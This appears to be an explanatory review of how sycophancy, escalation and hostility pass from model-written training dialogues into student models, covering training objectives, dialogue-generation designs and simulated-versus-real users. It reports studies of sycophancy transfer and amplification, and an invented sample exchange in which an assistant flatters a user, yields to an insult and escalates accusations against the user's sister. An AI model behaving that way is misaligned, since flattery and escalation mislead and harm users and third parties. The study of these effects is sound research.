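# Model-written dialogues as training data: how sycophancy, escalation and hostility are passed on, and when they grow

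## What model-written dialogues are and how a flaw could pass through them

A model-written dialogue is a conversation between a user and an AI assistant in which a language model wrote both sides. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, first learn to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. After this stage, called pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it again on example conversations, and models now write many of them.

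A model's habits carry over into the dialogues it writes. A model that flatters people will write assistants that flatter people, and a second model trained on those conversations may pick up the habit. In *Lecture 7* of a course on this later stage of training, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human feedback data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic feedback data has little noise but a lot of bias. A thousand annotators make scattered mistakes that partly cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake throughout a dataset.

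### Why developers generate conversations

Developers train on model-written dialogues mainly because they cost less than human data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-annotated example at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and the cost of a synthetic conversation at about one cent. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on each kind and trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. On general helpfulness, a few hundred dollars of synthetic data produced most of the improvement that synthetic data would ever bring. They attribute this early plateau to the quality of the data, since a single small model had written every conversation. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, and even then it beat the best synthetic result for only two of the three models. Human data costs even more in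 specialist fields. *APIDA-Chat* (2025), which covers assistants for programmers, describes hiring experts to write conversations as slow and expensive, and says companies increasingly prompt a model to talk to itself and then train another model on the result.

Privacy matters most as a reason to use model-written dialogues when the real conversations are sensitive. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) describes German medical conversations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, which a model wrote from structured records so that no real patient's data entered the set. The privacy argument is weaker for the largest developers because they have real conversations to draw on, which hospitals and universities mostly lack. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot companies. OpenAI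 and Microsoft disclosed that they may train on users' chats and offered a way to opt out, while Google and Meta said that they could do so but gave no clear way to opt out.

Even a developer with plenty of real chats has few long ones. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 1.61 exchanges per conversation in WildChat and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two best-known public sets of real chatbot use. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of the conversations in each set stop after one question and one answer. To fill this gap, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, added 10,000 model-written conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They then compared its replies late in a conversation with its replies to the same requests asked alone. The late replies won 30 per cent of these comparisons before the extra training and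 43 per cent after it, where 50 per cent would mean that the conversation did no harm. The same training lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.7 to 61.4.

In a self-play dialogue, one model, or two copies of it, writes both the user's and the assistant's turns. Graf and colleagues call this self-talk. A simulated user is any model that writes the user's turns.

### How one model learns from another's text

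In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to assign higher probability to the responses in a set of examples. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter shows the effect with a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common in text. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

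Training a model on model-written examples is called distillation. The model that wrote the examples is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert judges that distillation has largely replaced human writing for SFT, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

The mathematics of SFT gives a first idea of what should happen to a flaw. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability distribution over texts and $p$ the student's. Training on a large sample of the teacher's text minimises the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

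$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part depends only on the teacher, so training the student cannot change it. The second measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. If the teacher flatters in 30 of every 100 replies to some kind of message, the loss is lowest when the student does the same, so the objective itself neither removes the flattery nor exaggerates it. In practice, the trait can be weaker or stronger in the student than in the teacher, because the training sample is finite and the student starts with tendencies of its own.

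Preference optimisation works on pairs of responses to the same conversation, one chosen and one rejected. Banerjee and colleagues had a model write two candidates for the last assistant turn and let a second model vote 32 times on which was better. The commonest training method for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

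Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage; $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. $\Delta$ grows as training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the frozen copy. For any single pair the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so the model with the lowest loss is no longer one that imitates the chosen text. A small but consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses could in principle push a trait beyond the level found in either.

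### Scoring sycophancy, escalation and hostility

Sycophancy, escalation and hostility need definitions that a reader, or a model acting as judge, can apply to a transcript. This invented exchange contains all three. A user writes, "My sister still hasn't paid back the £200 I lent her in March. I think she's doing it on purpose." The assistant answers, "You read people very well. Someone who stays quiet this long knows what she's doing." The user replies, "So she's a thief. Why didn't you just say so, you useless machine?" The assistant responds, "You're right, I'm sorry. She is a thief, and she has probably been using you for years. Cut her off."

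Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user beyond what the facts warrant. The assistant's first reply praises the user for no reason and accepts a motive without evidence, and its second gives way to an insult that contained no new information. It would not have been sycophantic to sympathise, for example by saying that the wait sounds frustrating but that a late repayment does not prove intent. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores that kind of acknowledgement on a separate axis, because a test that treated warmth as yielding would favour cold models. The assistant would also have been right to change its mind if the user had produced a message in which the sister admitted that she never meant to repay. *FIGS* gives each whole conversation a score from 1 to 4. A 1 is a pass, a 2 is a failure that could be fixed by changing one clause, and a 3 is a failure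 that changes what the reply does. The exchange about the sister would get a 4, which is for a failure that is central to the reply or persists across turns.

In escalation, an emotion, claim or stance grows from turn to turn because each speaker builds on the other. In the example, a late repayment becomes a deliberate one, then theft, then years of exploitation, although neither speaker adds a fact. A single score for a whole conversation cannot show this growth. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) graded every assistant turn in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, rating the strength of escalation, sycophancy and six other behaviours from 1 to 3 wherever they appeared. Conversations with nearly the same average score could take very different paths. The grading was rough, however, as the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41 across the eight behaviours.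 The rubric also covers only the assistant, whereas escalation involves both speakers. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how people and chatbots influence each other and found that the dominant influence ran from the chatbot's own earlier messages to its later ones.

Hostility is insulting, accusatory or contemptuous language from either speaker. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses a similar label for simulated users' messages, covering insults, intimidation, coercion and blaming. A scorer has to record the target as well as the words, since the user in the example insults the assistant, and the assistant then directs its hostility at the absent sister. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran a list of hostile word patterns and a standard content-moderation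 model over 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two detectors hardly agreed (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.12). In a sample of messages that only the moderation model had flagged for harassment or hate, 8 per cent were aimed at the assistant; most of the others asked for toxic text about somebody else. Only 30 per cent of the word list's matches for insults were genuine. After correcting for such errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat the assistant in 0.9 per cent of their turns, a figure that includes attempts to override its rules. These were people testing chatbots in 2023, so the rate may not hold for ordinary use.

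### The loop and the loss mask

Let $M_g$ be the model at generation $g$. It writes a set of dialogues $D_g$. A filter $F$, which may be a set of rules or another model, discards some and leaves $F(D_g)$. Developers then train the next model on what remains:

$$M_{g+1} = \mathrm{Train}\big(M_{\mathrm{start}},\, F(D_g)\big)$$

$M_{\mathrm{start}}$ is either a fixed initial model, the same in every round, or $M_g$ itself. A trait can pass to the next round only through the dialogues if the start is fixed, but it can also pass through the model's parameters if training continues from $M_g$. Ordinary distillation from a stronger model is one round of this loop with a different model as the student. The filter can reduce a trait or amplify it. If a judge rates flattering conversations highly, $F(D_g)$ will contain a larger share of them than $D_g$.

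Training does not treat every part of a dialogue alike. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the loss mask decides which tokens it learns to produce:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The term $-\log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ is large when the model gave token $x_j$ a low probability given the tokens before it. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, set it to 1 on the assistant's tokens only, and this became the usual practice. Some developers narrow it further to the last assistant turn. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used both settings in one family of models. The version that answers directly learned from every assistant turn, while the version that reasons before answering learned from the final turn only, with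 each long conversation cut into as many as five training examples. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reversed the mask and trained on the users' side of WildChat to make a simulated user.

With the usual mask, the exchange about the sister does not train the student to call anyone a useless machine. But the insult remains in $x_{<j}$, the text on which the student's prediction depends, so the student learns to apologise and agree after an insult. Masked user turns still set the situations in which the assistant learns to respond. A dataset whose simulated users never lose their temper gives the student no examples of how to answer someone who does. If the users always push until the assistant gives in, the student sees many examples of giving in. Restricting the loss to the final turn removes the opening flattery as a target but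 keeps it as context, so the student learns to continue from a reply that was already sycophantic.

Training also differs from use in that the teacher wrote the earlier assistant turns in the SFT conversations, whereas in use the student wrote them itself. Lambert borrows a result from imitation learning, the study of how programs learn by copying an expert: if the student departs from the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step on the teacher's texts, its accumulated loss over $L$ steps of its own text can grow as fast as $\varepsilon L^2$. He offers this as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, but it is still a reason to distrust short tests of a student meant for long conversations.

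### Worsening, inheritance and growth

People often treat three separate questions about this subject as one: whether a conversation gets worse as it goes on, whether a student model inherits a flaw from its training data, and whether the flaw grows from one generation of models to the next.

Worsening is a change in one model's behaviour over the turns of a single conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour rose with turn number in conversations with simulated users, most steeply when the user showed signs of mania or psychosis. That result is not evidence about training. A student model is exposed to flawed late turns only if the training dialogues are long enough to contain them, and the helpfulness conversations that Banerjee and colleagues generated had one to three turns. A teacher model that flatters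 equally at every turn shows no worsening, but its students can still copy the flattery.

A student model inherits a trait if one round of training on a teacher's dialogues gives it more of the trait than it would otherwise have. Testing this requires a second student with the same starting point and similar data without the trait, because the first may have been sycophantic before it saw any dialogue. A trait can be inherited in every round and still weaken from one model to the next. Suppose an untouched model scores 10 out of 100 for sycophancy and a teacher scores 60. The teacher's student might score 40, and that student's own student 25.

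Growth is measured across the whole sequence of models. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, and then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' output. They call a trait amplified if it strengthens over the rounds, decayed if it weakens and maintained if it stays level. To count as amplified, a trait had to score at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first trained model, in the fourth round or later. This was rare under SFT from a fixed start. With enough data, a mystical and effusive tone that they call bliss held roughly steady for 20 rounds, so every student inherited it but it did not grow. DPO with a continued start reliably made some traits grow. The SFT data were single answers to questions about personal dilemmas, so the SFT results don't show what happens to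 a trait that appears only after a user pushes back.

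## How a model is made to write both sides of a conversation

A developer who wants model-written dialogues has to supply a topic, tell the model how each speaker should behave, arrange for the speakers to take turns and decide when they stop. After that the developer cleans the transcripts and sets the loss mask. The designs differ mostly in what the model has in front of it when it writes a turn:

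$$u_t \sim p_U(\cdot \mid P_U, h_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_A(\cdot \mid P_A, h_t, u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message in exchange $t$, $a_t$ is the assistant's reply and $h_t$ is everything before them. $P_U$ and $P_A$ are the instructions for the two sides. In a self-play dialogue, $p_U$ and $p_A$ are the same model, so both speakers can share a habit such as agreeing too readily, and neither is likely to object to it in the other.

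### One model writes the whole transcript

The cheapest method is to ask a model for the entire conversation at once. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGPT in *Baize*. Each conversation started from a seed, usually a question from Quora or Stack Overflow. The prompt described a human and an AI assistant chatting about the seed, set a label for each speaker's lines, and began the transcript with an exchange of greetings. It specified that the human would ask related questions and stop when they had no more. ChatGPT then wrote the rest of the conversation. The 111,500 dialogues for the first version cost about $100, or less than a tenth of a cent each.

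In this design $P_U$ and $P_A$ are the same text. The model writes the assistant's lines after reading what the user is going to do, which no assistant in real use can do. If a prompt asked for a user who complains and is then won over, the model could write an apology to fit that outcome. The *Baize* prompt set up a milder scenario, in which the user asks questions until there are none left. It did not ask for users who disagree, lose patience or give up, so a student model trained on the dialogues probably saw few of them.

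Xu and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT's replies were shorter inside a transcript than when it answered one message at a time. For version 1.5, they had ChatGPT answer each user message separately and replaced the old answers with the new ones. The average turn became about four times as long in the Quora dialogues and twice as long in the Stack Overflow ones. But the user's messages still followed from the old answers, so the user could ask for something that the new answer had already explained. For version 1.5, they also computed the loss only on the assistant's turns. The first version seems to have been trained on the user's turns as well, in which case an angry user message would have been a training target as well as context.

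### Two instances in separate roles

The alternative is to run two copies of the model, give each its own instructions and call them in turn. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used two instances of ChatGPT to make UltraChat, a set of nearly 1.5 million dialogues. They put much of their effort into the opening lines, because these fix the topic. For general questions, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions for each subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions. Other dialogues opened with a writing request, or with a passage from the web and a task based on it.

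The choice of topics can introduce a flaw into the dialogues. Ding and colleagues designed their dataset on the view that any interaction between a user and an assistant can be regarded as obtaining information. That view does not fit well when a user wants to be told they are right about their sister.

Separate instructions let the developer withhold information from the assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the simulated user received a summary of what a real user had wanted, while the assistant saw only the conversation. The study trained the assistant on live conversations with the simulator rather than on a fixed dataset, using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more probable. The simplest simulator was a model told to role-play as a human and to avoid giving too much detail. Another took its first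 message from a real conversation, and a third also received a random persona, such as an impatient person who expects fast answers. Prompting a model to role-play is still the most common way to simulate a user for training assistants, but the simulated users are more cooperative and better organised than real ones.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) explicitly instructed its speakers to cooperate. A model listed 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and ten tasks for every combination, which gave 25,000 conversations. In one of them, an actor assists an accountant with financial reports. Another model call made each task more specific, and both speakers received the result. The user then gave one instruction at a time. The assistant had to begin each reply with "Solution" and end it by asking for the next request.

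Under both prompts, the user and assistant shared an interest in completing the task, and the assistant had to help. It could decline for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because the task was beyond its ability. These reasons did not cover an instruction that was possible and legal but mistaken. If the accountant had asked for a report based on the wrong year's figures, the assistant would still have had to provide a solution. Following a poor instruction is not always sycophantic, since the user may know something the assistant does not. But these prompts discouraged the teacher from writing examples of justified disagreement.

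### Losing the role and failing to stop

Li and colleagues documented four failures in conversations between two copies of GPT-3.5. In role flipping, the assistant started giving instructions and the user carried them out. In other conversations, the assistant repeated the user's instruction back. It also gave what they call flake replies, such as promising to do something and then never doing it. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely, in some cases while remarking that they were stuck in a loop.

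Ding and colleagues also encountered role flipping. When the simulated user received only the conversation so far, it tended to write as an assistant. They countered this with prompts that described various user personalities and, in the writing tasks, with reminders of the conversation's purpose.

The usual loss mask is a likely explanation, since it leaves a chat model with a great deal of training in writing the assistant's turns and little or none in writing the user's. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports a workaround for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The researchers swapped the labels in the conversation history, so that the simulated user's earlier messages appeared as the assistant's and the real assistant's appeared as the user's. Both models then kept to the user's role better. Google's Gemma 3 did not need the swap. The swap works by having the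 model write in the assistant's position, as it was trained to do, so the simulated user may well also show an assistant's readiness to thank and agree.

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) measured role flipping in the *CAMEL* conversations. It was rare in the first six messages. Conversations that contained a flip averaged 20.1 messages, against 14.4 for the whole dataset. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that models find it harder to keep a role as a conversation grows, but part of the gap could arise because longer conversations give more opportunities for a flip. The flip rate also differed by up to ten times between the occupations assigned to the user, and differences in average length did not explain that.

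They found the flips by looking for disruptions, which were often full of irrelevant apologies and unhelpful praise. The same phrases would raise a score for sycophancy. A role flip also makes the loss mask select the wrong turns, because the mask is set by the speaker's label rather than by what the speaker is doing. In the conversation between the accountant and the actor, the accountant was offering solutions by the ninth message, and the actor, who was labelled the assistant, asked only for the next one. A student model trained on the assistant's turns would learn to give that empty reply.

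Li and colleagues advise that the assistant should not ask questions, because questions can make the two speakers swap roles. The *Baize* prompt likewise told the assistant to try not to ask any. This rule keeps the transcript orderly, but it removes the most natural way to check a claim without contradicting the person who made it. For example, an assistant that cannot ask whether the sister has said anything about the money has to accept the user's account or refuse to comment.

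*CAMEL* used an end marker to prevent the endless thanks. It instructed the model playing the user to reply with the marker alone once the assistant's responses had solved the task, and never before then. A conversation also stopped if the user gave no instruction for three rounds, if the assistant instructed the user, if either side reached the model's limit on text, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit controlled cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length because the model must read all the earlier messages to write each new one. To produce 40 messages of equal length, the two instances together read the equivalent of 780 messages.

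Under these rules, the only planned ending is a satisfied user. Other endings are treated as faults or as running out of room, so a developer who wants tidy data has a reason to discard them. As an invented example, say the assistant flatters in 30 of every 100 conversations, and the simulated user declares the task done in 90 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. The completed set would then hold 27 flattering conversations and 42 others, raising the share with flattery from 30 to 39 per cent before any quality filter was applied. The share rises in this way whenever flattery makes a simulated user more likely to end the conversation satisfied.

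Rules about length also affect how well simulated conversations represent real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* stopped at five exchanges because 91 per cent of the conversations in WildChat are no longer than that. This limit reflects ordinary use, but it excludes the long conversations in which a slow escalation would show. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* set a minimum that was too long to reflect ordinary use. To match the other simulators, it allowed UserLM, a model fine-tuned to write users' messages, to end a conversation only after the fourth turn, by which time most real users of chatbots have left.

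UltraChat was filtered after generation to remove excessive thanks from the user and the assistant's "You're welcome", with the aim of making the users more realistic. This removes the wording, but the simulated user is still as easily pleased, and the rest of the conversation can remain in the data.

### Sampling the user from the model's own format

Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, in which one marker opens each user message and another opens each assistant message. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user message. Each model wrote a plausible question and then answered it. There was no seed, persona or description of the user, so $P_U$ was close to empty. *Magpie* collected 4 million questions and answers. To lengthen a conversation, the researchers added another user marker after the answer and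 let the model continue.

The method worked even for models whose developers had masked the user's messages during fine-tuning. Xu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that these models still retain some memory of the instructions they were trained on, despite the masking, but they did not test this hypothesis.

In longer conversations the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes dropped the user's role. The remedy was a general instruction at the top saying that the user would ask initial questions and then related ones. This brought back a role prompt, which again described a user who asks questions and never objects.

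*Magpie* avoids the narrowness of a hand-made list of topics, but it gives the developer less control over the users, who are whatever the model produces by default. A safety classifier flagged less than 1 per cent of the data from either model and classed about 0.001 per cent as hate. That category does not cover ordinary rudeness towards an assistant, and the classifier checked only single exchanges. Even so, users sampled this way seem unlikely to teach a student model much about handling abuse.

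### Settling the task before the conversation

Errors matter more when the assistant has to do something, such as change a booking, than when it only talks. According to *APIGen-MT* (2025), such a conversation is difficult to generate in one pass because a single invented detail can ruin everything after it, and because each turn depends on what earlier software calls returned. The system therefore produces a blueprint of the task first. Once the blueprint is settled, a simulated human and an assistant play out the conversation it describes. For a changed booking, the blueprint might record which reservation the customer wants to move, what the rules permit and which software calls should make the change.

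Of the designs considered here, this one gives the developer the most control over the facts. The plan can include a simulated customer who insists on a refund that the rules forbid. The correct outcome is then known in advance, so a program can detect the error if the assistant gives in. The blueprint gives much less control over tone. An assistant could praise the customer's judgement in every message and still make all the right calls. And many of the conversations in which sycophancy does most harm, such as the one about the sister, have no correct final state to write into a plan.

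### How Olmo 3 combines the designs

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the clearest recent account of how developers use these methods together. It describes the training data for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Instruct version answers without a separate reasoning stage. The developers added model-written conversations with several user turns at two points.

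To teach the model to use software tools during SFT, the developers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write entire interactions, including the user's requests, the assistant's messages and the responses of tools that did not exist. Of the 200,000 interactions, 42.3 per cent (about 85,000) had more than one user turn. This current pipeline therefore still uses the idea behind *Baize*, that a model can write every part of a conversation. The prompts asked for varied patterns, including refusals when the assistant lacked the necessary information or tools. These refusals give the student model some practice in saying no, though not to a user who is mistaken.

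The second point is preference optimisation. The DPO data contain about 260,000 prompts, including 10,000 conversations that the developers extended from single prompts in an earlier dataset. They made half of these conversations by self-talk, in which a model took the original prompt and answer and wrote follow-up requests as the user. In later experiments on Olmo 3 with the same two methods, Graf and colleagues had the self-talk user change an earlier instruction, ask for clarification, or build on something new in the reply. None of these involves telling the assistant that it is wrong.

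For the other 5,000, which the developers call synthetic context, a model wrote questions related to the original prompt, or paraphrases of it. The developers placed these before the prompt as earlier user turns, each with an answer. In the version by Graf and colleagues, the model wrote each user turn independently and the original prompt came last. They chose this partly to avoid the drift that can occur when two speakers respond to each other.

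Writing the user's next message without sight of the assistant's reply helps prevent escalation, because the reply cannot provoke, flatter or encourage the user, and the two speakers therefore cannot keep building on each other. But it also means the student model gets no examples of a user reacting to a reply. The paraphrases represent a dissatisfied user trying again, but this user is dissatisfied however good the answer was and shows it only by rewording the question.

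Graf and colleagues raised the win rate of late replies from 30 to 43 per cent with synthetic context alone. The same number of conversations with self-talk mixed in raised it to 42 per cent, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little. When they cut every conversation in the mixture down to its first exchange before training, the rate still reached 40 per cent, so most of the benefit on this measure came from additional chat data and not from the later turns. The later turns contributed more on a second measure, which compared the student's replies with those of GPT-4. That score rose from 10.0 to 16.9 with the shortened conversations and to 20.7 with the full ones. None of these tests examined sycophancy or hostility.

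In both halves of Olmo 3's multi-turn data, the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are identical up to the last reply, so that neither version can be better in one turn and worse in another. A stronger model wrote the chosen reply and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. The pairings were GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its 0.6-billion-parameter version. Larger models write longer replies, so the developers kept only pairs whose replies differed by at most 100 tokens. They describe no similar limit on other ways a large model's replies may differ from a small one's.

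The resulting conversations contain very little disagreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the DPO data for users who correct the assistant on a matter of fact, which found 11 examples. Typically, the user asked for a fact that the first reply had left out, and both the chosen and the rejected reply supplied it. The search found no case of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure, although the model's tendency to do so more than doubled during this stage of training.

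## How simulated users differ from real ones, and what that does to the assistant

Real users write shorter and blunter messages than simulated ones, thank the assistant less and blame it more. This difference matters for training even when the loss mask leaves out the user's turns. Most research on the subject is about whether simulated users can replace people when developers test an assistant, so any conclusion drawn from it about training data is an inference. In two studies, however, people used assistants that had been trained with different simulators.

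### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. Zhou and colleagues also gave the 165 tasks to people, with three people per task. The simulators and the people all dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

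The human participants wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their turns, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o in the customer's role. They used a politeness marker such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3 per cent of their turns, compared with 49.0 per cent for GPT-4o. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, one participant replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". In the same task, GPT-4o began with "Sure!", gave both in a full sentence and ended by thanking the agent. The participant took eight turns and GPT-4o took three.

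People also used more accusatory language, such as "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to try another approach. GPT-4o tried another approach in 19.1 per cent of its turns, compared with 8.4 per cent for people. In one airline task, the agent looked up a reservation for the wrong trip. The participant answered "No" and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the customer's role, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found. A student model trained on the simulated version would get no example of an assistant dealing with a customer who just says no.

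Even the human participants rarely showed emotion openly. In a subset of 50 tasks, emotion words appeared in 1.3 per cent of their turns, and in the same share of GPT-5-mini's turns as a simulated customer. The simulators lack bluntness and blame more than emotion. The participants were also playing a role, and someone whose own flight had just disappeared would probably be angrier. The study counted words and phrases across all user turns, not only those that followed an agent's mistake, so it doesn't show how customers react to a particular error.

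An easy customer raises the agent's completion rate. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of the tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

### What the realism index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each habit $m$, such as writing very short turns, they compare the simulator's rate $M_m$ with the people's rate $H_m$:

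$$\mathrm{Dice}_m = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M_m, H_m)}{M_m + H_m}$$

The result is 100 when the rates are equal and 0 when only one side ever shows the habit. Applied to the overall averages for GPT-4o, the formula gives these scores:

| Share of the user's turns with | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
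| a change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |
| an expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |

Averages of such scores give four behavioural components: communication style ($D_1$), how the user gives out information ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reactions to errors ($D_4$). The index adds two more and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\big)$$

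ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

One group of participants scored 92.7 when compared with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7 and Llama 4 Maverick at 73.7. GPT-4o scored 71.2. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

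The index measures hostility poorly. Accusatory language is one of three habits in one of six components, so a simulator that never accuses anyone loses at most 5.6 points for it. The formula also compares averages, so a simulator that is slightly curt in every conversation could match a population in which most people are civil and a few are abusive.

The simulated user's ratings matter if a developer also uses them to decide which conversations were good. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a scale with only three steps. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for whether it would use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, which tests whether the database ended up in the right state.

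### Other tasks and other users

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the shopping half of τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as users. Politeness markers again appeared about twice as often in simulated users' turns (39.2 per cent) as in people's (19.9 per cent). They also appeared in more of the agent's turns when it talked to a simulated user (52.0 per cent) than when it talked to a person (41.1 per cent). SFT trains on the agent's turns, so a polite simulator can make the training targets more polite even when the user's turns are excluded from the loss.

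The same agent completed 67.0 per cent of the shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who keeps only successful conversations would therefore end up with different training data depending on the simulator.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were easier for the agent than real ones on some tasks and harder on others. They sorted tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the American participants, and on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0 per cent. Chance would produce some of this pattern. With only five runs per task, an agent that failed all five was probably unlucky as well as facing a hard task, so it would do better with almost any new set of users.

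The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The user was the main cause in 62.2 per cent of the failures with people and 40.0 per cent of those with simulated users. Simulated users who follow their instructions accurately make fewer mistakes, so the assistant has fewer occasions to give way to a mistaken user, and the dialogues contain fewer examples of it correcting one.

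Real users also differ from one another. The agent succeeded on 50.6 per cent of tasks from white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of those from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A student trained with a simulator that resembles the average American customer may still be badly prepared for many other users.

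Customer service conversations have fixed goals, so they may make people seem more businesslike than they usually are. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compared seven ways of simulating a user with about 1,000 real, open-ended chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from travel planning to mental health. The simulated users praised the assistant far more, expressed joy more often and told it more about themselves. Real users typed an average of 150 words in a whole conversation, while GPT-4o-mini, told only to act as a human user, averaged 418, and GPT-5.2, given a persona written for the task, averaged 2,102. A model trained on dialogues built this way learns to write its replies in contexts full of user approval.

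In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) studied which behaviours simulators leave out and which they make up. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster. On their scale, where 0 means identical, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing.

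The clusters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, show that it rarely produced the terse, commanding messages that real users send, and that it invented enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells. But it was good at reproducing users who reject a proposed solution or point out an error. So a current simulator can disagree, though more warmly than people do, at least about code, where the instructions give it a goal and a bad answer plainly fails to meet it.

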